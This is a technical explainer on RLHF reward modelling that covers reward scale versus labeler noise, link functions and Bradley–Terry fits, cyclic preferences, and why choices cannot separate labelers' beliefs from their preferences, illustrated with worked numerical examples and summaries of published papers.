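The best policy depends on the reward r and the KL coefficient λ only through the ratio r/λ. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability, the trained policy picks the better one with probability σ(reward gap/λ). For a gap of 1 and λ = 0.5, this is 0.881. Doubling the scale of the reward raises it to 0.982, but doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged.

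Under the unit-noise convention, the learned gap is α times the labelers' actual gap, so the policy's probability is σ(α × gap/λ). If a company replaces its labelers with more careful ones who have exactly the same preferences, and α rises from 1 to 2 while λ stays fixed, the effect is the same as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO has the same property, because λ converts its log-probability ratios into units of reward.

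This is usually not a serious problem for developers, because they choose λ by trying several values and comparing the results, which compensates for any scale factor shared by all prompts. They can also adjust λ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their 2019 experiments. The scale then doesn't matter, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change which policy scores highest within a given KL divergence from the starting model.

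No single λ corrects a scale that varies between prompts. With λ = 1 and the learned gaps of 2 and 0.5, the policy gives the better recipe a probability of 0.881 and the better proof 0.622. With the actual gap of 1, it would give both 0.731. Training therefore has the weakest effect on prompts where labelers find answers hardest to judge. This caution may be sensible if the labels on those prompts are unreliable, but the developer did not choose it.

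The original form of GRPO centres the rewards at each prompt and divides them by their standard deviation. This removes differences in α between prompts, along with any real differences in how much the choice of answer matters. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three answers give the same training signal as rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

### Adding helpfulness to harmlessness

Many developers train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then add their scores. Suppose answer A is 1 unit more helpful than B, and B is 1.5 units more harmless than A, with α = 1 for both groups of labelers. The sum favours B by 0.5. If the labelers who judged helpfulness had been twice as consistent, with the same values, their reward model would show a gap of 2, and the sum would favour A by 0.5.

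Weighting the two rewards doesn't solve this by itself. Under unit noise, the weighted sum is w_h·α_h·h + w_s·α_s·s, where h and s are the labelers' actual rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and α_h and α_s are the labelers' consistencies on each. Each weight matters only through its product with a consistency that nobody has measured, so setting the weights equal doesn't establish how much harm is worth how much help.

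Standardising both rewards replaces the arbitrary scale α with one that depends on how much the rewards vary across the reference answers. A harmlessness gap of 0.2 counts as 2 if the standard deviation of harmlessness in the reference set is 0.1, but as only 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1. Whoever assembles the reference set therefore sets the relative weight of the two rewards, probably without meaning to.

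Asking people about the trade-off works better. If labelers who consider both qualities choose A half the time, then 1 unit of helpfulness is worth 1.5 units of harmlessness to them on those scales. This holds however consistent they are, because σ(0) is 0.5 for every α. When labelers are not indifferent, the ratio of the two coefficients still gives the exchange rate as long as α is constant.

The comparisons have to include pairs in which the qualities conflict. Shen and colleagues note that choices carry no direct information about combinations of rewards that never differ between the compared answers. They used inferred weights to mix the parameters of specialised models, each trained on one reward. Their simulated users were language models given personalities, which also judged the outputs. After 100 comparisons per user, the judges preferred the resulting models' outputs to those of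 an equal mixture in 91.7 percent of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1 percent for image captions and 64.3 percent for stories. The result supports inferring trade-offs from choices, but it is weaker evidence about the strength of anyone's preferences, because the method rescales every comparison so that its largest reward difference is 1.

### Known margins

To separate strength from consistency, a developer needs a quantity whose size in reward units is already known. Money would work if the developer knew its value to the labeler. Suppose the two labelers from the start of this section choose between A and B again, but this time B comes with a bonus worth exactly 1 unit of reward. This known margin distinguishes them, because she now picks A with probability σ(2 × (1 − 1)) = 0.5, and he picks A with probability σ(1 × (2 − 1)) = 0.731.

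Khorasani and colleagues worked out when margins are enough. In their model, each comparison has a score

(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)/q,

where m is the known margin and q is the prompt's noise. If the scores are given, they determine q and every compared reward gap unless some function h of the answers satisfies m = h(winner) − h(loser) for every comparison. Such a function would let the rewards absorb the margins, and the scale would be free again.

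With comparisons of A with B, B with C, and A with C, margins of 1, 1 and 2 fail the condition, because h can be 2 at A, 1 at B and 0 at C. Margins of 1, 1 and 3 satisfy it. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third then cancels the rewards and leaves −(1 + 1 − 3)/q = 1/q. A prompt with a single comparison of two different answers cannot satisfy the condition.

That is the usual situation in preference data. Khorasani and colleagues checked the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 training sets, in which labelers also mark the strength of each preference, and treated those marks as margins. Excluding records that compare an answer with itself, the condition held for none of HelpSteer2's 6,765 prompts and for 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756. Even for those 12, the condition would identify the scale only if the scores were known, and strength marks do not provide them.

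The researchers pooled information across prompts by training a small network to predict each prompt's scale from its text, restricting the scale to between 0.5 and 2. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a separate reward model rated their best policy's answers above those of ordinary DPO 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent for the same method with a constant scale. These results come from one training seed, and they are better evidence that the training method is useful than that it recovers the noise level. The researchers proved that, without length normalisation, their method can give two prompts different scales merely because the answers to one vary more in length.

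### Graded ratings

When a labeler says "slightly better" or "much better", she may be supplying her own margin between the two rewards, depending on what she means by those words.

If "much better" means that the difference she perceives exceeds 2 units of reward, the two labelers can be told apart. She says that A is much better with probability σ(2 × (1 − 2)) = 0.119, while he says so with probability σ(1 × (2 − 2)) = 0.5. If "much better" expresses confidence instead, the threshold is a multiple of the noise. With a threshold of 2 noise units, both say "much better" with probability σ(2 − 2) = 0.5, so the scale of the reward is again confounded with the noise. The added assumption is therefore that the thresholds are fixed in units of reward and are the same at every prompt. If they can vary freely between prompts, they can offset any change of scale.

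Strength ratings do contain information. Khorasani and colleagues took HelpSteer3 answers with at least three judgments, held out one labeler's judgment, and looked at cases where the others all preferred the same answer. When the others' average strength was between 1 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, the held-out judgment matched their preference in 96.35 percent of 3,236 cases. When the average was above 1.5, it matched in all 3,929. But, as they acknowledge, either a large reward gap or a small noise level would produce this pattern. The ratings predict whether other people will make the same choice, which the product of α and the gap already describes.

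### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021) builds a theory of preference on this regularity. The theory assumes that a person choosing between two options feels a difference in utility that varies from one occasion to the next. The sign of this difference determines which option she picks, and its size determines how long she takes, with larger differences giving faster choices. The theory does not require knowing the exact curve relating utility difference to decision time.

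If people choose faster when their preference is stronger, response times can show which option someone prefers on average without any assumption about the shape of the noise. Choice frequencies alone are not enough, because someone who picks A 60 percent of the time might slightly prefer A on most occasions and very strongly prefer B on the rest, so that B is better on average. The choices of B would then be fast. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if, for every time limit, the choices made within that limit include at least as many of A as of B.

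Their second theorem concerns preference strength. It assumes that the felt differences vary symmetrically around their average, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. If a person picks A with probability p above one half, the time by which she has made the fastest (1 − p)/p of her choices of A corresponds to a felt difference of exactly twice the average. This is because differences below zero, which make her pick B, occur with probability 1 − p, and by symmetry so do differences above twice the average.

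For the two labelers with p = 0.881, the relevant point is the cutoff for the fastest 13.5 percent of their choices of A, where the felt difference is 2 for her and 4 for him. If both take 10 seconds divided by the felt difference, the times are 5 seconds and 2.5 seconds, and his faster choices show that his preference is stronger. An analyst who knows only that the curve relating response time to felt difference slopes downward can tell which gap is larger, but not that it is twice the other. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) show more generally in *Time is Knowledge* that an analyst who knew the curve exactly could recover the whole distribution of felt differences. One who knows only its direction can detect only properties that stay the same however the scale is stretched.

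The comparison between the two labelers fails if one is simply a faster reader. Benkert and colleagues suggest correcting for speed with a baseline question, though this would not help if one person found the actual question more confusing. They also raise a more basic objection, using an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. People choose a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the same trip without it quickly and almost always, but they hesitate between Paris and Rome. The first choice is fast because the options are easy to compare, even though the preference is worth only a dollar. Response times therefore separate preference strength from consistency only among pairs that are about equally hard to compare, and identifying those pairs is the problem response times were supposed to solve.

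*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) weakens the assumption to make it usable in RLHF. It compares response times only within a group of similar records, such as those of one labeler, and uses only their order. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest, adds a dummy item with a score of zero at the end, and fits the reward gaps with the Plackett–Luce model. If two comparisons have gaps of 2 and 1, the correct ranking has a probability of 0.486, the same as for three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. When a group has only one comparison, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

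On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method needed only 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers, with four judgments per pair. They scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Real response times did poorly. The researchers suspect that the recorded times also included the time workers spent filling in reasons and other ratings. Using workers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear improved the score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four workers who judged each pair improved it by 3.0 points.

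Of the three signals, only agreement adds no new kind of data. The share of four people who pick A is a rough estimate of the probability of choosing A, which depends on the product of α and the reward gap, and also on any differences in taste among them. The success of agreement as a signal suggests that reward models benefit from better estimates of that product, but these estimates still don't separate preference strength from consistency.

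## How far the result depends on the assumed choice model

A developer needs a link function to turn choices into reward gaps. This is the assumed curve from reward difference to choice probability. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, and Thurstone's older model uses the cumulative normal curve (the probit link). Both curves can fit the same choices but give different rewards.

Suppose a labeler picks A over B 80 percent of the time, and B over C 80 percent of the time. Under the logistic link, the reward gap in each pair is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The gap between A and C is then 2.773, which predicts that she picks A over C 94.1 percent of the time. Under the normal link, the gaps are 0.842 each and 1.683 in total, which predicts 95.4 percent. If nobody has compared A with C, both models fit the data perfectly.

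Part of the difference between 1.386 and 0.842 is only a change of unit, but the links also give different ratios between gaps. If B had beaten C 99 percent of the time, the gap between B and C would be 3.3 times the gap between A and B under the logistic link, 2.8 times under the normal link, and 1.6 times under a linear link, where the probability rises in a straight line from 50 percent. Suppose the starting model gives all three answers equal probability, and the developer sets λ so that the trained policy favours A over B by four to one. The policy then favours B over C by 99 to 1 under the logistic link, 46 to 1 under the normal link, and about 10 to 1 under the linear link.

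### What survives an unknown link

Some conclusions hold for any link function that rises with the reward gap and gives even odds when the gap is zero. An answer that wins more than half of its comparisons with another has the higher reward, and a pair that splits 99 to 1 has a wider gap than a pair that splits 80 to 20. Both conclusions assume that choices depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, measured on a single scale.

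The choice of link can change even the order of answers that nobody has compared directly. Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats C 95 percent of the time. Under the logistic link, D scores 2.944 above C and ranks above A. Under the normal link, D scores 1.645 above C and ranks below A.

Comparing A with C would help to tell the curves apart, but even if the labeler's other probabilities were known exactly, it would take more than a thousand comparisons for the difference between 94.1 and 95.4 percent to reach two standard errors. The comparison may also rule out both curves without identifying the right one. For example, the labeler from earlier sections who picks A over C only 80 percent of the time doesn't fit Bradley–Terry with a constant α, but she does fit a flatter curve that gives 0.731 at a gap of 1 and 0.80 at a gap of 2.

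Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proved that rich enough comparisons determine the reward without any assumption about the curve's shape. Suppose two reward functions explain the same choices, each with its own link. A pair with a wider gap under one must have a wider gap under the other, so some increasing function m converts the first set of gaps into the second. Now take three answers whose neighbouring gaps are u and v. The outer gap is u + v under the first reward function, and gaps must also add up under the second, so

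m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If the data contain such triples across the whole range of gaps, m can only multiply every gap by the same number, so the reward is fixed except for its unit and a constant for each prompt. But the labelers must compare all three pairs in each triple, and a prompt with only two answers contributes no triples. Kallus's training methods therefore assume this kind of identification.

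Kallus also simulated how much a wrong link function hurts performance. The probability of choosing the better answer was 0.5σ(4(u − s)) + 0.5σ(4(u + s)), where u is the gap between the answers and s controls the departure from the logistic curve. At s = 1.5, the largest value tested, the better answer wins 56 percent of the time when the gap is 1 and 94 percent when it is 2. Under a logistic model, those win rates would imply that the second gap is more than eleven times the first. DPO did well at s = 0 and got worse as s grew. The best method at every s estimated the curve from the data while training the policy.

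In an experiment in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the true link was linear, and most of the methods that assumed a logistic link did much worse as a result. One of them still learned useful behaviour because it got the direction of the differences right, though not their size. Both experiments simulated choices using a link that the researchers picked, so they show that a wrong link can worsen performance but don't measure how poorly the logistic link fits people's choices.

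### When no reward function fits

Changing the curve helps only if choices follow one scale, and a cycle rules that out. Consider a labeler who picks the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and otherwise picks the shorter one. A is slightly more accurate than B, which is slightly more accurate than C, but A is also the longest and C the shortest. She picks B over A and C over B because they are shorter. Between A and C the difference in accuracy is obvious, so she picks A. Her rewards would have to satisfy r(C) > r(B) > r(A) > r(C), which is impossible. Tversky produced cycles of this kind in the laboratory in 1969, using gambles. (A group can also produce a cycle when none of its members does.)

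If labelers prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, each two times in three, and compare the three pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same reward. A model that nearly always answers A before training on this reward will therefore still do so afterwards, even though labelers usually prefer B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes an alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy chooses each answer a third of the time.

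The odds of choosing one answer over another can also depend on which other answers are shown. Luce's axiom, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, rules this out. Suppose labelers split evenly between A and B, and a developer then adds B′, a copy of B with a few words changed. The labelers who like A still choose it, while the rest split evenly between B and B′. The shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the odds of A over B rise from 1 to 2. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to these three-way choices puts A's reward 0.69 (ln 2) above B's, whereas a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairwise choices gives them equal rewards.

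A third kind of failure can occur without a cycle or extra options. Suppose that A and B take different approaches to a question, and C is B with an obvious typo. Labelers pick A over B 55 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent, and B over C 95 percent. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. On a single scale with that order, A would beat C at least as often as B does, whatever the link. As with the snack choices, A beats C too rarely to fit, here because B and C are much easier to compare than the other pairs.

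### What the fitted reward recovers

A developer who runs the software on such data still gets a reward function. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what it represents. They start from the records themselves, without assuming that true rewards exist. Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of records in which answer y beat answer y′ at prompt x. A Bradley–Terry model can represent the choices exactly if and only if some positive function h satisfies

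P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that labelers compared. The left side is the odds that y beats y′, which Bradley–Terry sets to exp(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), so the reward is log h. This is the loop condition from the section on the zero point in another form, because odds that are ratios of h multiply to one around every closed loop.

Their second result concerns how the records came about. Suppose that, for each prompt, winners come from a distribution p₊ and losers independently from a distribution p₋. The odds that y beats y′ are then p₊(y)p₋(y′) divided by p₊(y′)p₋(y), which has the required form. Bradley–Terry fits exactly, and the score is

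r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)).

For example, if A, B and C make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of winners and 20, 30 and 50 percent of losers, their scores are 1.10, 0 and −1.61. A beats B in 75 percent of the records that contain both, as these scores predict.

Developers sometimes build comparison data by taking "good" answers from a strong model and "bad" ones from a weak model. Bradley–Terry then fits perfectly, even if no person has compared anything. The reward measures how much more likely an answer is to come from the strong model than from the weak one, so if the strong model uses more bullet points, bullet points will raise the reward. A good fit to Bradley–Terry is therefore no evidence that the reward measures anyone's preferences.

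Conversely, if choices follow Bradley–Terry, some independent pair of distributions would produce the same choice probabilities, but the actual winners and losers need not be independent. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign that the model may not hold, for instance when someone made each winner by editing the loser. Dependence alone doesn't prove that the model fails. In any data set where no answer is compared with itself, knowing that A won rules A out as the loser, so winner and loser are dependent even if the labelers follow Bradley–Terry perfectly.

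Their third result covers data that do not fit. They show that the expected training loss equals

C + Z · E[KL(p ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))],

where p is the true probability that y beats y′, and C and Z do not depend on the reward. The average E runs over pairs in proportion to how often labelers compared them. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with the most frequently compared pairs counting most. Mathematicians call this a projection. If an exact fit exists, the weights don't affect the answer, provided the comparisons connect all the answers. Otherwise, the reward depends on the weights as well as on the labelers.

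Pukdee and colleagues altered simulated choice probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry model fitted them but the closest one stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned reward, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for data that did follow Bradley–Terry.

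### The same labelers, different rewards

The example with the typo shows how much the weights can matter. The labelers' choice probabilities are the same in every row of the table, and only the mix of pairs changes. C's reward is set to zero. The last column gives the trained policy's probability of answering B when λ = 1 and the starting model gives each answer probability 1/3.

| Pairs compared | Reward of A | Reward of B | Policy's probability of B |
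|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 1.06 | 1.43 | 0.52 |
| A–B ten times as often as each other pair | 1.30 | 1.17 | 0.41 |
| Only A–C and B–C | 0.41 | 2.94 | 0.88 |
| Only A–B and A–C | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When labelers compare all pairs equally often, the model scores B highest although most people prefer A to B, because B's wins over its own misspelt copy raise its score so much. Comparing A with B more often restores the majority's order. In the last two rows, the model fits all the recorded choices exactly, so the developer could not detect the problem from the data.

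In RLHF, the mix of answer pairs that labelers compare is largely a by-product of engineering choices. The answers usually come from the current policy, so the mix changes with each round of training, and also when developers change the sampling temperature or filter out near-duplicates. A developer could then see the learned reward change between rounds and wrongly conclude that the labelers' preferences had changed.

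*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which fitting a Bradley–Terry model also reverses the ranking of whole groups of answers. The example divides four answers into two groups. The average log odds of the choices favour the first group, but the closest Bradley–Terry model gives the second group the higher average reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that the way answers are sampled for comparison also matters when users differ in their preferences. It measures how far a policy can fall short of the best achievable average utility. For RLHF, this shortfall has no upper limit if the two answers in each pair are sampled in a correlated way.

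### Order and size in policy training

The effect of a wrong link depends on how the developer uses the reward. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the reward leaves that choice unchanged, but it can alter a policy trained with a KL penalty. For example, squaring rewards of 2, 1 and 0 gives 4, 1 and 0, which preserves their order. But with λ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, it raises the policy's probability of giving A, the highest-scoring answer, from 67 to 94 percent.

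Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, build on the first case and argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks any two answers as the true reward does. Bradley–Terry is one way to achieve order consistency. Another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost, without showing it the opponent, and to use the classifier's log odds as the reward.

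Sun and colleagues' argument is sound for best-of-n, and more generally where the task is to find the single best answer. It does not extend to the KL-penalised policy, nor to tasks where an action has uncertain results. If outcomes A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, an action that always leads to B is as good as an even gamble between A and C. Rewards of 4, 1 and 0 keep the same order but make the gamble better. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also analyses a soft variant of best-of-n that draws one of the n answers at random using the estimated rewards, so the sizes of the rewards matter there too. Sun and colleagues also define order consistency across prompts, which comparisons within prompts cannot establish, so they recommend asking labelers to compare answers to different prompts.

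Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take up the KL-penalised case and ask which increasing transformation a developer should choose. Suppose one answer beats a good reference answer 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. With raw Bradley–Terry rewards and λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, although a reader might barely notice the difference. (A normal link, scaled to agree with the logistic at 80 percent, would give a factor of about 3.5.)

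They propose that the policy should imitate the starting model conditional on its answer being good, where "good" means that a labeler would prefer it to the reference. This leads to the transformed reward

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)).

The transformed reward rises almost linearly while an answer is well below the reference, and flattens out above it. In the example, the factor falls from 10 to 1.01. Subtracting the reference's reward is essential because the result of a curved transformation would otherwise depend on the arbitrary constant at each prompt.

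The transformation also changes what happens when a developer adds two rewards. Suppose one answer beats the references 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats them 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. The raw rewards have the same sum, so high harmlessness makes up for mediocre helpfulness. The transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. When Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed rewards gave clearly better results on the two qualities together, as judged by a separate model.

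That is a good reason to use the transformation, but it doesn't show that the transformed reward is closer to what labelers value. The comparisons measure how often an answer beats the reference, while the judgment that going from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth very little comes from the researchers' definition of the goal. *InfAlign* (2024) goes further and uses a calibrated reward, which reflects an answer's rank among the starting model's answers. It then applies a transformation suited to the procedure that will use the policy, such as best-of-n. This discards the sizes of the gaps between the original rewards and replaces them with gaps set by the developer's choice of transformation.

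### Bradley–Terry as an approximation

The assumed choice model is restrictive. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that it makes a single reward determine every preference. The model can still be a good approximation, and the case for it is stronger than its assumptions suggest.

The exact shape of the curve matters little for predicting choices. Logistic and normal curves scaled to agree at 80 percent never differ by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Most preference data sets contain one comparison per pair, so sampling error will usually hide a difference of that size. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve is preferred because it fits empirical data better and is mathematically convenient.

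Assuming the wrong link function also distorts the order less than the example with D might suggest. If choices follow one scale and labelers compare all pairs equally often, a better answer wins more often against every opponent. Bradley–Terry then ranks the answers by their total wins, so the order is correct whatever the true link function is. Sun and colleagues assume only that labelers are more likely to choose correctly when the true gap is wider, and show that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels also gets nearly all of the true order right.

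The alternatives also have drawbacks. A model that can represent cycles has to evaluate answers in pairs, so 100 answers to a prompt require 4,950 evaluations instead of 100 scores. A model with a free link function requires triples, which ordinary data lack.

Bradley–Terry is usually reasonable for choosing among a few sampled answers, as long as labelers have compared the answers in a balanced way and find the pairs about equally hard to judge. It is least reliable for estimating the size of large reward gaps. When labelers prefer one answer at least 99 percent of the time, small differences in the assumed choice curve produce large differences in the inferred reward, and therefore in the KL-penalised policy.

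## Why a choice does not separate beliefs from preferences

Suppose that Bradley–Terry holds exactly, α is 1, and unlimited comparisons have fixed the reward gap between two answers at 1. The developer still can't tell whether the labeler cares a great deal about correctness and thinks one answer is slightly more likely to be correct, or cares less about correctness and thinks the difference in likelihood is larger.

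### The argument

Labelers are often unsure what an output is worth, because its worth depends on facts they cannot see. If they choose by expected worth, which weighs each possibility by how likely they think it is, and the data contain only their choices, then any two combinations of belief and preference that give the same expected worths also give the same data. No number of comparisons can tell such combinations apart.

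For example, suppose three labelers compare two summaries of a medical study. One summary sounds confident and the other hedges, and each may or may not be correct.

- Nina thinks the confident summary is correct with probability 0.8 and the hedged one with probability 0.5. A correct summary is worth 3.33 more to her than a wrong one, so the reward gap is 0.3 × 3.33 = 1.
- Omar puts the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.5, but correctness is worth 10 to him. His gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1.
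- Ruth has the same beliefs as Nina, but correctness is worth only 1 to her. She also likes the confident style, which is worth 0.7. Her gap is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 = 1.

All three pick the confident summary 73.1 percent of the time. Their choices would differ if someone they trusted checked the summaries against the study and told them the result. The table gives the probability that each would then pick the confident summary.

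| Result of the check | Nina | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Both summaries are correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Only the confident one is correct | 0.97 | over 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Only the hedged one is correct | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0.43 |

An ordinary preference data set contains only the top row.

Comparing more answers doesn't help, because the ambiguity covers all of them at once. Let b(s | y) be the probability that a labeler gives to possibility s after reading answer y, and let u(y, s) be what the answer is worth to her if s is true. Then

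r(y) = Σ b(s | y) · u(y, s),

where the sum runs over the possibilities. Comparisons determine r(y), up to the usual constant, but not how it divides into b and u. If the labeler cares only about what she can see, u(y, s) equals r(y) for every s, and her beliefs drop out. If she cares only about correctness, and it is worth w to her, she must think that answer y is correct with probability (r(y) + k)/w for some constant k. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, these probabilities could be 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 with w = 4, or 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with w = 10. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so w has to be at least 2, but the comparisons reveal nothing else about it. A labeler who cares only about truth and one who cares only about appearances can therefore produce exactly the same comparisons.

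Restricting the beliefs could help in principle, since a real labeler judges similar answers in similar ways. Helzner's model does this by using the same formula for every option to turn its features into beliefs about its consequences. In his simulations, choices still carried little information about beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one could almost exactly offset a change in the other. He claims that realistic amounts of data barely separate the two, not that they are strictly unidentifiable in his model.

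### Savage's convention

Economists and philosophers met this problem from the other side, because they wanted to learn people's beliefs from their bets. Leonard Savage gave the idea its standard form in 1954. In his framework, a person is unsure which state of the world is the true one. (These are not the states that an agent passes through in reinforcement learning.) An act is an option that has some consequence in each state. If her preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising

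Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where p(s) is her probability for state s and f(s) is the consequence of act f in that state. The theorem seems to recover both parts from her choices, since only one p fits, and only one u apart from its zero and unit.

This uniqueness depends on a convention that the same consequence has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that no choice could ever refute it. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the algebra. Take any other probabilities q that give every state some chance, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). Then

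p(s) · u(f(s)) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)),

so every act keeps its expected utility and every choice stays the same.

Comparison labels also fail to separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose a program keeps crashing because of a bug in either its login code or its reporting code. Answer A fixes the login code, answer B fixes the reporting code, and answer C only apologises. Two labelers both value an apology, or a fix to the wrong code, at 0. The first thinks the bug is in the login code with probability 0.75 and values fixing the bug at 2 wherever it is, so A, B and C are worth 1.5, 0.5 and 0 to her. The second thinks the two causes are equally likely. He values fixing a login bug at 3, because it locks everybody out, and fixing a reporting bug at 1. The answers are also worth 1.5, 0.5 and 0 to him, so his choices match hers on every pair.

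Now suppose the trained system calculates from the server logs a 0.4 probability that the login code is to blame. By her values, A is worth 0.8 and B 1.2, so the system should fix the reporting code. By his, A is worth 1.2 and B 0.6, so it should fix the login code.

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the point about Savage's convention with a currency example, which Baccelli adapts. Suppose someone thinks a trade deal is as likely to pass as to fail, and her bets in dollars show this. A euro will buy two dollars if the deal passes and one if it fails. If an analyst observes her bets in euros and assumes that a euro is worth the same to her either way, the analyst will conclude that she gives the deal a 2/3 chance of passing. The inferred probability depends on the analyst's choice of currency, even though her beliefs are the same.

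Frank Ramsey tried to get around the difficulty by starting from an "ethically neutral" event, one that a person does not care about in itself. To find such an event from choices alone, an analyst can look for one where the person doesn't mind whether she gets prize A if it happens and prize B if it doesn't, or the other way round. But as Baccelli points out, she would also be indifferent if she thought the event had a 1/3 chance and prizes were worth twice as much to her when it happened. The analyst therefore has to assume the neutrality that the test was meant to establish.

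### Why simplicity does not settle it

Biases and forgetfulness, like mistaken beliefs, can lead a person to act against her own preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) combine all such factors into a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. They ask whether someone who knows a person's behaviour perfectly could work out both her planner and her reward function.

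"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The paper then applies an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a system follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the policy's shortfall in reward at least half as large as the worst possible one.

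Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores the reward. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour also generates that behaviour with one short extra step, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. For example, the person might want nothing and act as she does anyway, or her only desire might be to do exactly what she does at every moment.

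Choosing the simplest explanation also does not rule out the opposite of a sensible one. If a planner and a reward fit the choices, the same pair with both signs reversed fits them too, and is about equally simple. Nina thinks the confident summary is 0.3 more likely to be correct, and she values correctness over error by 3.33, so her reward gap is 1. Someone who thinks the summary is 0.3 less likely to be correct, and values error over correctness by 3.33, has the same reward gap. Bradley–Terry has a similar reversal, in which α and r both change sign, and researchers exclude it by assuming that α is positive.

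These results depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, partly because a full explanation would have to quantify every human bias. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

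Nobody fits absurd planners to preference data, so the more useful part of the paper for RLHF is its discussion of what can supply the information that choices lack. People routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions not learned from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. A developer has to make some too. For example, a developer might assume that labelers want summaries to be correct. This rules out the person who prefers errors, but not Nina, Omar or Ruth.

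### Attitude to risk

People with the same beliefs and goals can still differ in how they treat a gamble. Suppose a long answer gives the user 4 units of help if it works and nothing if it doesn't, while a short answer always gives 1 unit. A labeler picks each half the time, so they must be worth the same to her. She may be risk-neutral and think the long answer works with probability 0.25, since 0.25 × 4 = 1. Or she may think it works with probability 0.5 but value help at the square root of its amount, since 0.5 × √4 = 1. Economists usually model risk aversion this way, with each further unit counting for less.

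Rank-dependent utility theory, a rival to expected utility, offers another explanation. The labeler could count every unit equally and still think that the long answer works half the time, but weight its success by only 0.5² = 0.25. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses theories of this kind, along with state-dependent utility, and argues that their representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

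These explanations lead to different advice once the trained system knows more than the labeler. If the long answer actually works with probability 0.4, it is worth 1.6 to the risk-neutral labeler, so she should get it. It is worth 0.8 with square-root utility and 0.64 with the squared weight, so in both cases she should get the short answer.

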